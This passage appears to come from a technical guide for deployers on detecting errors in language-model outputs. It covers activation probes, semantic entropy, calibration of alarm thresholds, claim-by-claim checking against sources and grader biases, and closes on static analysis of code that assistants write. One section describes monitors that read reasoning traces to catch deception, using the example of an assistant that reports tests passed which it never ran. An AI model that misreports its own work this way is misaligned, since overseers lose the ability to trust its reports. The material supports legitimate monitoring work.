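| Probe that looks for a consistent direction in paired activations (CCS) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The best probe beat every other method in the table, but the worst probe was barely better than guessing, so access to activations does not guarantee a good detector. Perplexity beat semantic entropy on every task except code. It also used a fraction of the compute, because methods that generate the answer several times, such as semantic entropy, consistently used the most. None of the methods did well on summaries.

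Two features of the set-up affect these numbers. Semantic entropy was computed from only five samples per question, fewer than in most other studies, and the probe was trained on examples from the same dataset it was tested on. A deployer's questions will rarely match the probe's training examples so closely. Tan and colleagues found that probes usually did worse on self-consistent errors when trained on a different set of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

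#### Finding invented names and dates in long answers

Most of this research uses questions with one short answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find errors inside long answers, which mix true and invented details. The probes score entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end, so a probe can score it while the model is still writing, without waiting for a whole claim.

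For training data, the researchers combined 2,280 fact-seeking prompts with a new set about ten times as large, covering specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. They asked the models for as many specific details as possible, to give them more chances to invent some. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, or invented, so a true but obscure detail could count as an error if the search failed to find it.

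A person who independently searched the web agreed with the labelling model on 84% of 50 entities, but the sample is so small that this figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. In a second check, the model found 729 (81%) of 904 errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities.

The simpler of their two probes is linear. For token $i$, with activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ taken from a layer near the end of the model, it calculates

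$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. Training uses two penalties. One compares every token with its label, and counts tokens inside an entity ten times as heavily because most tokens lie outside one. The other uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last digits may be wrong, so the probe needs a high score on those digits and not on "born". Training starts with the token-by-token penalty and gradually shifts to the one for whole entities. In use, each entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

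The second probe is trained together with small additions to the model's layers, a technique called LoRA. This improves detection but can change what the model writes. When the researchers added a penalty for such changes, an 8-billion-parameter model behaved almost as it had originally, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.89.

The next table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the recall when the method flags 10% of the good items.

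| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Maths solutions | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The probes did well on the medical and maths tests, though the researchers had not trained them on either. The maths result is more surprising because some of the training prompts covered medical topics. The maths solutions contain no names or dates to check, so the probes may have picked up a more general sign of error. The trivia scores are probably inflated because the researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly on all five tries or wrongly on all five, which removed the borderline cases.

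Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, losing less than 0.05 AUROC. Probes trained on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones, so a deployer whose assistant writes long answers can't save money by labelling only short ones.

Obeso and colleagues also had each of five models read answers written by the others. A probe usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on these than on its own model's answers. A deployer using a closed model could therefore run a probe on an open model as it reads the finished answers, though this adds an extra processing step. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacked the information needed to recognise true statements in it. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so a probe on a small open model may do much worse on answers from today's best closed models.

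A second model can also help detect self-consistent errors, which a model repeats when asked the same question again. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. When Tan and colleagues combined probes on two models, the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Phillips and colleagues got a similar benefit within a single model by combining semantic entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness, except on their hardest set of medical questions, where the probe didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets.

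#### What the entity probe misses

The probes by Obeso and colleagues are designed to detect invented entities, but many false statements wrongly link real entities. For example, a model may write that a scientist joined a real academy in 1946 when that scientist never joined it. The labelling model sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes catch some of these errors, but the method isn't designed for them. It also doesn't target answers that contradict a document in the model's input, which may be the most important kind of error for the furniture shop.

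The error rates are also too high for routine use. The LoRA probe catches 72% of the invented entities in long factual answers at a threshold that also flags 10% of the real ones. If 2% of the entities in production were invented, only 13% of its flags would be correct. An answer with 20 real entities would have an 88% chance of at least one false flag, assuming false flags occur independently.

Obeso and colleagues say their probes aren't reliable enough for production. They tested a system that stops and declines to answer when any token's score passes a threshold. When the threshold was strict enough to reduce errors meaningfully, the system also lost about half of its correct answers.

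### The written reasoning trace

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can contain evidence that the answer leaves out. For example, a coding assistant might write in its trace that it couldn't run the tests, and then tell the user that all of them passed. A second model can read the trace and flag the contradiction.

The method suits outputs that misreport the model's own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor for what it calls deception, meaning an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. On a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal test set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

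That precision may not hold in production, because it depends on how common deception is. The card doesn't give the share of deceptive conversations in the test set. If it was half, the published figures imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the non-deceptive conversations. The rate in production must have been much lower, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of all gpt-5-thinking responses. So either deceptive conversations made up less than about a tenth of the test set, or its non-deceptive conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

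The table shows three possibilities for gpt-5-thinking, all of which fit the published 2.1% if recall in production was also 84%.

| Good responses flagged by mistake | Responses that are deceptive | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 1.0% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 0.7% | 29% |

A difference of about one percentage point in the false-alarm rate determines whether most flags are right or wrong. The same monitor can also have different precision on two models. If it wrongly flagged 1% of good responses from each, its precision would be 80% for o3 but 53% for gpt-5-thinking, because o3 deceived more often. OpenAI would have to review a random sample of production flags to learn the actual precision.

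Some flags are also less serious than the word "deception" suggests. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in one category, which covers decisions not to cite sources when the instructions required them. In many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite.

This check requires the full trace, so a deployer can't use it if the supplier returns only a summary or nothing. Reading the trace as well as the answer also adds to the cost of monitoring. In tests that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer traces generally helped. But the trace reveals only what the model writes in it, and later safety documents, including OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, report that it is becoming a weaker signal.

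### From a score to an alarm

Token probabilities, semantic entropy and most probes produce a number, so a deployer has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. The deployer can set it to keep the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that are flagged, below a chosen limit. This requires a calibration set of past outputs that reviewers have judged.

Suppose the set has $n$ good outputs, and a threshold would flag $k$ of them. In one method that Schirmer and colleagues tested, the threshold is acceptable for a limit $\epsilon$ if

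$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

With 199 good outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The calculation adds 1 to allow for the next output, which could be as unusual as any in the set. With fewer than 19 good outputs, only a threshold that never raises an alarm can meet a 5% limit.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over many possible calibration sets, but a deployer has only one, and with that set the rate may exceed the limit. A stricter rule keeps the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of possible sets. By an exact binomial calculation, its threshold could flag only four of the 199, so it misses more errors.

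A monitor that checks a response many times as the model writes it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole responses, using the most suspicious score in each. This would also fix the problem with 20 entities, because the limit would then apply to whole responses instead of single entities.

In tests, this simple threshold kept false alarms within the limit and flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through on average. How many errors it caught depended on the score. It caught nearly all of one set of harmful outputs using a checking model trained for that task, but less than 80% of another set using a general-purpose safety model. A deployer can instead limit missed errors, but must then accept however many false alarms result.

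#### Combining several scores

If a deployer uses four independent scores and lets each flag 10% of good outputs, about 34% of good outputs will get at least one flag. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, describe a way to combine scores without this inflation. They first convert each score into a p-value, which shows how unusual it would be for a good output:

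$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of good calibration outputs with a score at least as high}}{1 + n}$$

If 6 of 199 good outputs scored at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 7/200, or 0.035. The method then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. For four scores and a false-alarm rate of 10%, leaving out a small safety margin, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. One p-value below its limit is enough for an alarm, so two fairly suspicious scores can trigger one just as a single very suspicious score can. For example, if the four values are 0.015, 0.020, 0.30 and 0.60, the smallest is above its limit of 0.012, but the second is below its limit of 0.024, so the method raises an alarm.

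At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination caught 82% to 91% of the bad cases on trivia questions, depending on the model, and 57% to 71% on questions about a passage. Single scores sometimes did better. For one model, a simple comparison of wording caught 73% on the passage questions, but only 45% on trivia. A deployer that doesn't know which score suits its traffic is safer with the combination.

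These results have three weaknesses. All four scores measure disagreement among the same 20 answers, so ten or twenty identical wrong answers would get normal scores on all four. The labels also favour such scores, because the researchers counted a question as bad if more than two of its 20 answers were wrong, even when the rest were right. Finally, the theory guarantees the false-alarm rate when the calibration set is large enough, but the researchers' standard set of 1,000 was too small for a strong guarantee, and in the experiments they adjusted the limits by hand to reach a false-alarm rate of 10%.

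#### Choosing a limit and keeping it valid

The right limit depends partly on how many flags reviewers can read. At 50,000 answers a day, a false-alarm rate of 5% would give the furniture shop roughly 2,500 false alarms a day. If reviewers have time for about 100, the limit has to be 0.2%, and by the simple rule above the shop needs at least 499 good outputs for calibration. More errors also go unflagged at the lower limit.

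The calibration set has to resemble the outputs the monitor will check. Past answers about sofas may give the wrong threshold when the shop starts selling lamps, and a new model version can shift every score. The shop should record which model and prompt versions produced the calibration set, and recalibrate when either changes. If reviewers mark wrong answers with suspicious scores as good, the threshold rises and similar errors pass without an alarm. Detecting whether errors are becoming more common takes a separate test on many outputs over time, because each alarm is about a single output.

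## Checking statements against sources

To discover that its returns page was out of date, the furniture shop has to compare the model's answer with something outside the model, such as the shop's current help pages, because the model's own signals could not have revealed the error. Automated checkers usually break an answer into separate claims and check each one.

### From one paragraph to a verdict

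Suppose that on 10 November 2026 the shop's assistant writes to a customer:

> The Alder table is solid oak and seats six. It was our best-selling table last year, and it would look lovely in a bright kitchen. You can return it within 60 days for a full refund. If it arrives damaged, collection is free.

A language model first splits the paragraph into claims that a checker can judge without seeing the rest. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out four steps: pick a sentence with something checkable, rewrite it to make sense alone, work out how its parts relate, and split it into claims. The model stops early if the sentence has no verifiable claim or makes no sense without its surroundings.

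Here the model replaces "it" with "the Alder table" and "last year" with "2025", which it can work out only if the log includes the date of the answer. It drops the remark about the kitchen because that is an opinion, leaving five claims. The checker then searches the documents the assistant retrieved and judges each claim against them.

| Claim | Evidence in the retrieved documents | Verdict | True on 10 November? |
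|---|---|---|---|
| The Alder table is solid oak | Product page: oak veneer | Contradicted | No |
| The Alder table seats six | Product page: seats six | Supported | Yes |
| The Alder table was the shop's best-selling table in 2025 | None | Undecided | Yes |
| A customer can return the Alder table within 60 days for a full refund | Old returns page: 60 days, full refund | Supported | No, the limit is 30 days |
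| Collection is free if the Alder table arrives damaged | Old returns page: free for damaged goods, $40 otherwise | Supported | Yes |

The last column comes from the shop's sales records and current rules, which the checker didn't have.

Finally, the shop combines the verdicts into a claim error rate. The rate is 20% if the shop counts the undecided claim as correct, 25% if it leaves the claim out, and 40% if it counts the claim as an error.

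Each step can go wrong, though splitting plain factual text into claims usually preserves its meaning. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and another 13 needed context to make sense.

Conditions are easier to lose during extraction. If the model shortens the last sentence of the example to "Collection is free", the checker will find the $40 charge and mark a correct statement as contradicted. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) notes that such an omission may become apparent only after the check, and proposes judging an extracted claim by its effect on the final verdict. The shop could check a sample of claims twice, once as extracted and once with the surrounding text, and have a person read those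 whose verdict changes.

Splitting too finely distorts the error rate. If the model also extracted "The Alder is a table" and four other equally trivial claims, the rate in the example would fall from 20% to 10%. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites research showing that trivial claims can easily inflate scores this way.

If too few statements are dropped before checking, a model's examples and hypothetical cases may be wrongly counted as errors, because a checker will find no evidence for them, as *DecMetrics* (2025) warns. Dropping too many statements hides real errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used a language model to filter out ambiguous and unverifiable statements from 14 public test sets, which removed about 42% of the collection. A deployer should therefore record how many statements it drops.

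A checker can miss evidence even when it has the right document. *Verify with Caution* (2025) notes that some checkers have to read long documents in pieces, in one case of 500 tokens. If one piece ends with the heading "Made-to-order furniture" and the next begins with "No returns", neither piece alone shows that made-to-order furniture can't be returned. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting a claim into smaller ones helps only when the evidence matches each smaller claim and the verdicts on those claims are reliable, and that it can otherwise make checking worse.

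An answer can also mislead when every claim in it passes the check. For example, "The shop gives full refunds within 30 days" is true as a general rule, but it misleads a customer whose table was made to order and can't be returned. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats such half-truths as a separate kind of failure, which its method doesn't solve. A list of claims covers only what the answer contains, so a checker has to look for omissions separately.

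### Faithfulness and truth

A claim is faithful if it agrees with the documents the model was given, and true if it agrees with the world. In the example, the documents support three of the five claims, and a different set of three is true. The 60-day claim is false even though the documents support it, and the best-seller claim is true but has no support in them.

The 60-day claim matches its source, so a better support check won't catch the error. The shop can catch it by running the check twice, first against the documents in the log and then against the help pages in force when the assistant answered. If a claim passes the first check and fails the second, the logged document was probably outdated.

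Faithfulness is still worth measuring separately, because current models add unsupported claims even when given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often models do this in summaries. The latest models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

### Small models that check support

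A support-checking model reads a document and a claim and returns the probability that the document supports the claim. The deployer typically counts 0.5 or more as "supported". Because the model only has to compare two texts, it needs less general knowledge than a chatbot and can be much smaller. MiniCheck-7B, a common baseline, has 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained a general open model on 14,000 examples from an existing dataset and 21,000 generated by a far larger model.

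Researchers usually compare these checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. The test portion has 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here $TP$ is the number of supported claims that the checker passes, $FN$ the number of supported claims it rejects, $TN$ the number of unsupported claims it rejects, and $FP$ the number of unsupported claims it passes. The score is the average of the share of supported claims passed and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The first three scores in the table come from *ThinknCheck* (2026) and the last two from Hobbs and Hinson.

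| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, without examples in its prompt | 75.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck-1B, trained to write out its reasoning | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4-max, 27 billion parameters, best published average in November 2026 | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore, three models combined | 79.5% |

A model with one billion parameters comes within about 1.5 points of the best systems. This may be partly because flawed labels limit how high any system can score. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of their test examples, most of them from LLM-AggreFact, were ambiguous or had the wrong label. After they corrected or removed these, MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers, and OpenAI's much larger o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck-7B was weakest on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

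Checkers with similar scores can make different errors. GauntletScore accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones, averaged over the datasets. One of its three component models, used alone, accepted 89% and caught 67%. Long documents with a single wrong detail were especially hard. On news summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and the component caught 21. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 of these summaries that the component misjudged, eight of them because it checked the summary one sentence at a time. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they have released its verdict on every claim so others can recompute the score.

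A checker's average score is also a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular subject. MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0% on a set of scientific claims, no better than guessing, and ThinknCheck-1B scored 64.7%. On biographies, a smaller version of MiniCheck was right on 83% of about 3,000 claims, close to GPT-4o's 84%, according to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025). *FISCAL* (2025) reports that training on financial examples raised MiniCheck-7B's accuracy from 72% to 87% on similar examples. On two financial test sets from other sources, the same training raised accuracy only from 69% to 76% and from 59% to 63%. The furniture shop should therefore test any checker on a few hundred of its own labelled answers before relying on it.

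### OpenAI's measurement on production prompts

A support checker can't assess an answer without a source document, and most questions to ChatGPT don't come with one. In August 2025 OpenAI published error rates for answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grader with web access extracted the claims in each answer and looked for major and minor errors. The table compares two of ChatGPT's faster models with browsing on. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

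| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| All claims per response | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Incorrect claims per response | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The newer model, gpt-5-main, had a 26% lower share of incorrect claims and made 38% fewer incorrect claims per response. The second gap is larger because the model also made fewer claims overall, including fewer correct ones.

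The unit matters even more for anyone who wants to know how many users received an error. If errors were independent and every response had 6.5 claims, the share of gpt-5-main's responses with at least one error of any size would be

$$1-(1-0.096)^{6.5}\approx 0.48$$

That is about four times the share with a major error. The real figure is probably between 11.6% and 48%, because errors tend to cluster in particular responses. The same answers can therefore be described as "about 10% wrong" or "up to half wrong".

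Error rates were also higher on the production prompts than on public tests. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking with browsing got at most 1.0% of claims wrong on three public sets of factual questions, compared with 4.5% on the production prompts. The set-ups differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap, but a deployer relying on the public tests would have expected far fewer errors.

### Did the grader find more errors than people did?

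OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that it could trust the grader because the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

Research on other datasets gives this argument some support. Seo and colleagues had four models judge 1,749 statements against documents, and at least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of them. Other models then screened the reasoning behind these verdicts, and 344 cases passed. Two researchers examined each of the 344:

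| Finding | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |

In the clear cases, the human label was wrong more often than the model. But the screening favoured the models, because it left out roughly 350 disputed statements where the model's reasoning looked faulty. The researchers also read the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have swayed them.

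The counts before and after correction imply that most of the 117 corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". In those cases, people had reported errors that weren't there. The study therefore doesn't confirm OpenAI's argument that people overlook real errors.

OpenAI's own figures are also hard to reconcile. The grader marked 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims incorrect. Suppose the people judged a typical set of these claims. Even if they accepted every claim the grader marked incorrect, that would explain only 9.6 points of the 25% disagreement. The other 15.4 points would be claims that the people marked incorrect and the grader passed. The people would then have reported more errors than the grader, and OpenAI's conclusion would hold only if more than a third of the errors that only the people reported were false alarms. OpenAI may instead have used a set with unusually many errors or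 difficult claims, but then the 75% agreement doesn't show how well the grader does on ordinary traffic.

Raw agreement between the grader and people is a weak measure, since a grader that never flags anything scores well when errors are rare. Inspecting only their disagreements can't reveal errors that both missed. A stronger test would give experts a random sample of agreements and disagreements, without showing them who gave which verdict. The experts' answers would also let the deployer correct its measured error rate for the grader's mistakes.

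### Known faults of graders

A model used as a grader may be too lenient towards models of its own family, because models trained on similar data can learn the same falsehoods. In the tests on public questions, OpenAI used o3 to grade answers from its own models, including o3. The grader found over five times as many errors in o3's answers as in gpt-5-thinking's, so it didn't simply favour its own answers. But every answer came from an OpenAI model, so the tests couldn't show whether o3 was lenient towards OpenAI's models in general.

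A deployer can measure a grader's leniency toward its own model family by adding a second grader. Suppose the first grader marks 4% of claims wrong for a model of its own family and 8% for a rival's model. If a grader from a third company marks 7% and 8% wrong on the same answers, about three points of the first grader's four-point gap look like leniency. Graders from different companies are also less likely to miss the same errors, since Tan and colleagues found that when a model makes a mistake consistently, a model from another family seldom makes the same one.

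GauntletScore combines models from three providers and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it kept 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest component alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. The combination therefore suits a team whose reviewers are overwhelmed by false flags better than one more concerned about missed errors.

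#### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to a grader's prompt can change its verdicts. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, 11 of the 12 general models they tested did better. A prompt without examples may not make clear whether "about 1,000" matches "1,000.3", or whether a nickname identifies a person.

Graders can also make mistakes that look like faults in the model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules. OpenAI investigated and found that some of the errors were the grader's.

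Before relying on a grading prompt, the shop can test two reasonable wordings on the same few hundred labelled answers. If the verdicts differ on 5% of the answers, a one-point difference between two models graded with different wordings means little. The shop should then keep one wording and record its version with every verdict.

#### Weak and circular web sources

A grader that searches the web can find the same mistake copied across several pages. For the 60-day claim, it might find the old returns page on a discount-code site, a forum post quoting that site, and a customer's post quoting the assistant, in which case it could count the assistant's own error as evidence for the claim.

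GauntletScore counts evidence from the same origin only once. But Hobbs and Hinson switched off web search for their benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well this rule works on the open web. A simpler safeguard is to give the grader a list of preferred sources, with the shop's current help pages first, and to require a date for any rule that can change.

For its public tests, OpenAI limited its grader to three searches per claim, required links and excerpts as evidence, and let it answer "unsure". The excerpts let a reviewer spot a circular source without repeating the search. OpenAI also instructed the grader to count a claim as an error only if the evidence contradicted the original response as well, so that mistakes made in splitting the response into claims would not count against the model.

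#### Changes to the grader

Changing the grader can change a model's measured error rate even when the model stays the same. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and that 4.8% of its responses had a major error. When OpenAI measured the same model again for the GPT-5.2 release in December, the figures were 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, according to Lyubimova, who described the new charts on the news site AIgazine.

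One rate had fallen by three-quarters while the other had risen by half. The grader, the prompts, the way of splitting claims, or the model's settings may have changed, so a chart combining the August and December figures would show a trend that may have nothing to do with the model. Lyubimova's article is a secondary source, but its figure of 8.8% of GPT-5.1 responses with errors matches OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), which gives 91.2% of that model's answers as free of errors.

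Comparisons with later releases are even harder. The factuality results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) come from deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI warns that these results don't reflect how often errors occur in production. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged as containing errors.

A deployer that updates its grader can avoid a break in its error-rate record by running the old and new versions on the same stored answers. If the old grader finds errors in 3% of them and the new one in 5%, the two-point difference comes from the change of grader. The supplier may also update the model behind the grader without notice, so the deployer should request a dated version and regularly rerun it on a fixed set of labelled answers.

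### Checking everything, a sample, or the risky topics

Suppose the shop's 50,000 daily answers contain an average of 6.5 claims each. Suppose also that checking a claim against supplied documents takes 2,000 tokens of reading and 100 of writing, and that checking it on the web takes 15,000 tokens of reading and 300 of writing. The table uses OpenAI's launch prices for GPT-5.2, $1.75 per million tokens read and $14 per million written, and excludes search fees.

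| What the shop checks | Answers a day | Cost with supplied documents | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 50,000 | $1,600 | $9,900 |
| High-risk topics, 10% of answers | 5,000 | $160 | $990 |
| A random 2% | 1,000 | $32 | $200 |

Staff time can cost much more than the grader. If 2% of the claims were unsupported, a checker with GauntletScore's average error rates would flag about 63,000 claims a day, and only 8% of the flags would be right. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes to examine each of their disputed cases. At that speed, reading one day's flags would take about 4,200 hours. The shop's staff would be faster on familiar rules, but no shop could read them all. Checking every answer therefore makes sense only with a much stricter threshold, or if software acts on the flags, for example by sending the customer a link to the current rule.

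A random sample needs far less reading and shows how common errors are across all topics, but a 2% sample will miss about 98% of the errors. Checking only high-risk topics, such as refunds and product safety, protects the customers who would lose most from a wrong answer. However, it doesn't measure the error rate on other topics, and it misses any refund question that the topic filter misclassifies. The shop can do both by checking all high-risk answers and a random sample of the others.

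With cheaper checkers, a deployer can afford to check more statements. Hobbs and Hinson cite a system that combines ten small open models and costs about 1/64 as much as a leading model, with balanced accuracy about 2.9 points lower. A deployer can also send only doubtful claims to an expensive model. In GauntletScore, two cheap models both rated the claim as supported with high confidence in 20% of cases, and 98.7% of those ratings were right. The other 80% still went to the expensive model, so the saving was modest. Hobbs and Hinson had tuned the system for accuracy, and a deployer could save more by accepting the cheap models' ratings more often, at the risk of passing more errors.

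## Finding vulnerable code, invented packages and leaked data

Suppose the furniture shop also gives its web developers a coding assistant. Comparing claims with documents does little to make the assistant's output safe, because code may do exactly what the developer asked and still let an attacker in. But ordinary programs can do much of the checking, because they can parse code, look up packages in public registries, and use the shop's records to see which customer an address belongs to.

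### How static analysis works

Static analysis examines code without running it. Say a developer asks for a page that lists a customer's orders, and the assistant writes:

```python
email = request.args["email"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line takes an email address from the web request, the second inserts it into a database command, and the third runs the command. The code works for ordinary addresses but, like the login form described earlier, it lets a visitor type database commands, because the database receives a single string in which nothing marks the part the visitor wrote. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands.

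The simplest check is a pattern rule. A tool converts the code into a tree of its grammatical parts, so that spacing and variable names don't matter, and searches the tree for patterns known to be dangerous, such as a database command joined to a variable and then executed. Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used free tools, rely heavily on rules like this. The database rule would raise a false alarm if the variable held a fixed table name that no visitor could change.

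Data-flow analysis reduces such false alarms by following each value through the program. The tool has a list of sources, where outside input enters, and a list of sinks, where that input can do damage. Here `request.args` is a source, so the tool marks `email` as untrusted. The second line passes the mark to `query`, and the third passes the marked value to `cursor.execute`, a sink, so the tool flags the code. The tool would not mark a table name that the developer had typed into the program.

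The usual repair is a parameterised query:

```python
email = request.args["email"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = %s"
cursor.execute(query, (email,))
```

The repaired code sends the address separately from the command, and the database treats it as data whatever it contains. The code now passes both checks, because the pattern rule finds no joined string and the data-flow tool finds that the marked value reaches only the place reserved for data.

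The repaired page still lets anyone who types in a customer's email address see that customer's orders, because the code never checks who is asking. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that tools overlook this kind of error because their rules look for dangerous lines of code, and a missing check often leaves no pattern to match.

### What static analysis misses

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two tools with human judgment on 1,080 Python samples from GPT-4o. Each task was designed to provoke a particular weakness, and reviewers found the targeted weakness in 39% of the samples. The last row of the table is calculated from the other three.

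| Flagged by | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, which specialises in data flow | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools | 30% | 76% |
| At least one tool | 58% | about 50% |

Even combined, the tools missed about two in five vulnerable samples. Semgrep missed roughly 200 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged roughly 200 secure ones. Because these errors cancelled out, it passed 60% of the samples, close to the reviewers' 61%, and would look almost perfect if only those totals were compared. The reviewers looked only for each task's intended weakness, so some samples they passed may have had other flaws.

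One of the missed flaws was in code that redirects visitors to another page. The code checked that the new web address began with a trusted site's name, but an address for a different site can begin the same way. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, and neither tool flagged it. When Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned the risk of such redirects, the model found and fixed the problem. A grader that reviews code may do better with a list of specific weaknesses than with a general request to check security.

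Two tools can disagree about whether security has improved. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), researchers had ten models write C and C++ code, first as an ordinary assistant and then as a security-minded one. CodeQL found fewer types of weakness in the security-minded code (29, down from 37), but Snyk Code found more (12, up from 10).

Running the code can expose flaws that static tools miss. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had a small OpenAI model look for weaknesses in 654 Python files that had passed both Bandit and Semgrep, and try to exploit them in an isolated environment. The model obtained at least partial evidence of an exploitable flaw in 95 files, or 14.5%. Both static tools had missed several common types of flaw, including easily cracked password storage and predictable random numbers used for security. The files came from collections built to study insecure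 code, so the rate in ordinary code is probably lower. The same model proposed and confirmed each flaw, so some confirmations may be wrong.

#### Incomplete code and written advice

Chatbots often supply only a fragment of a program. In Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues' *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the Python samples averaged 26 lines. *JCoffee* (2020) explains that most static tools can't analyse a fragment that refers to missing parts of the program. Some text-matching rules still work on fragments, but they can't follow a value into a missing function. The shop can avoid the problem by scanning the whole file after a developer pastes the code into it. The deployer of a public chatbot can't do this because it never sees the finished program.

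Written advice is even harder to check, because there is no code to analyse when the assistant tells a developer to open the storage settings and make the folder public. A grader can compare the advice with a short list of actions that the shop forbids, such as making storage public, switching off certificate checks or giving every user administrator rights. The shop can also scan its settings each night to find any public folder, regardless of who suggested the change.

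#### Language models as code reviewers

A language model can read code fragments and prose, and can look for missing checks. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which seven models consistently beat leading static tools at finding security defects during code review. Small open models have done much worse. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), they raised many false alarms, and one flagged Python's built-in constant for Monday as a password. They also took 30 to 90 seconds per file on a local server. The shop could run static tools on everything and use a strong model for code that handles logins, payments or customer data.

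### How often current models write vulnerable code

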